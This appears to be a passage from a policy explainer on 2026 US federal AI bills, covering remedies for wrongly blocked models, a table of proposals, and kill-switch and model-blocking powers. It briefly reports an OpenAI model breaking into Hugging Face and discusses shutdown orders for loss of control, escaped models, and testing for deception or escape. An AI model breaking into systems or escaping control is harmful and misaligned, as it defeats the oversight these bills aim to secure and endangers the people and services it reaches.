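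A fair remedy for a wrongly blocked model depends on how long the block lasts. A developer can plan for a delay of a week or two by offering its model for testing earlier, so it could reasonably be expected to accept one. After that, the government should have to prove its case or lift the block. Compensation would be fairer still, but it might make officials too cautious to block anything. An automatic end date would limit the damage and cost much less.

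Mistakes also harm customers, especially when the government acts after a release. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and some of them lost a tool they used to defend networks. After the order ended, the new classifier blocked more of customers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Holding a model back before anyone depends on it does less harm than taking it away, which is a good reason to give testers more than two weeks.

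### The federal bills of 2026

Rozenshtein concluded from the June order that Congress should legislate a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic repeated its call for such a law. Members of Congress have proposed several versions.

| Proposal | Main requirements and powers | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Public safety frameworks, audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft, 4 June |
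| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, incident reports and an emergency power to suspend or limit a model | Introduced in the House on 23 July and sent to two committees |
| Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" bill | A way to shut down each covered model, and government orders to use it | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | A duty to design against catastrophic risks, and a power to block releases | Under negotiation in the Senate in September, with no public text |
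| Cantwell's framework | Federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits | Principles without bill text, 7 October |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the draft Great American AI Act, whose main duties would apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Its sponsors say that states' safety rules, including California's and New York's, would continue at the federal level and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

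This suspension of state law drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said the draft did too little to justify overriding the states. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and House Democrats rejected it within hours. If Congress replaced the state laws and then underfunded the federal auditors, developers could face less scrutiny than they do now.

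In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended it as a targeted approach focused on a handful of companies (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The act would create licensed independent verifiers and let the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of the bill. In the invented case, the company could argue that a weakness known only to a few testers posed no imminent risk. The act would also give the commerce secretary clear legal power to do roughly what Lutnick did in June, so the definition of "imminent" and the quality of the verifiers' evidence would matter a great deal.

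Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill days after the news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2 million a day for having no way to shut a model down and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company that disobeyed an order for 18 days could owe $360 million. Carson and Steinhauser both support the bill. The bill fits an escaped model better than the invented case, in which the model does what a malicious user asks. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

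The Senate draft would deal most directly with a danger found before release. It would let the federal government block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, is negotiating the bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz says the bill concerns catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which would include the weakness in the example. Like the Great American AI Act, the bill would override state AI laws. Semafor described it as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

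Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is not part of those negotiations. Under her framework, NIST would set standards that also cover open-source models, and both government and outside groups would test models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who would give weapons tests to national security experts and leave tests for deception or escape to outside specialists. This division makes sense because the knowledge needed for weapons tests is often secret. But the framework leaves the penalties for a model that fails to later discussion.

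Bills without such powers have moved faster. In June, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee passed a package of ten, on subjects including AI education, federal data and the reporting of flaws in AI systems. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The White House and some Republicans in Congress prefer voluntary standards and self-regulation. Even the senators who want a power to block releases disagree about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz wants a role for "independent judges".
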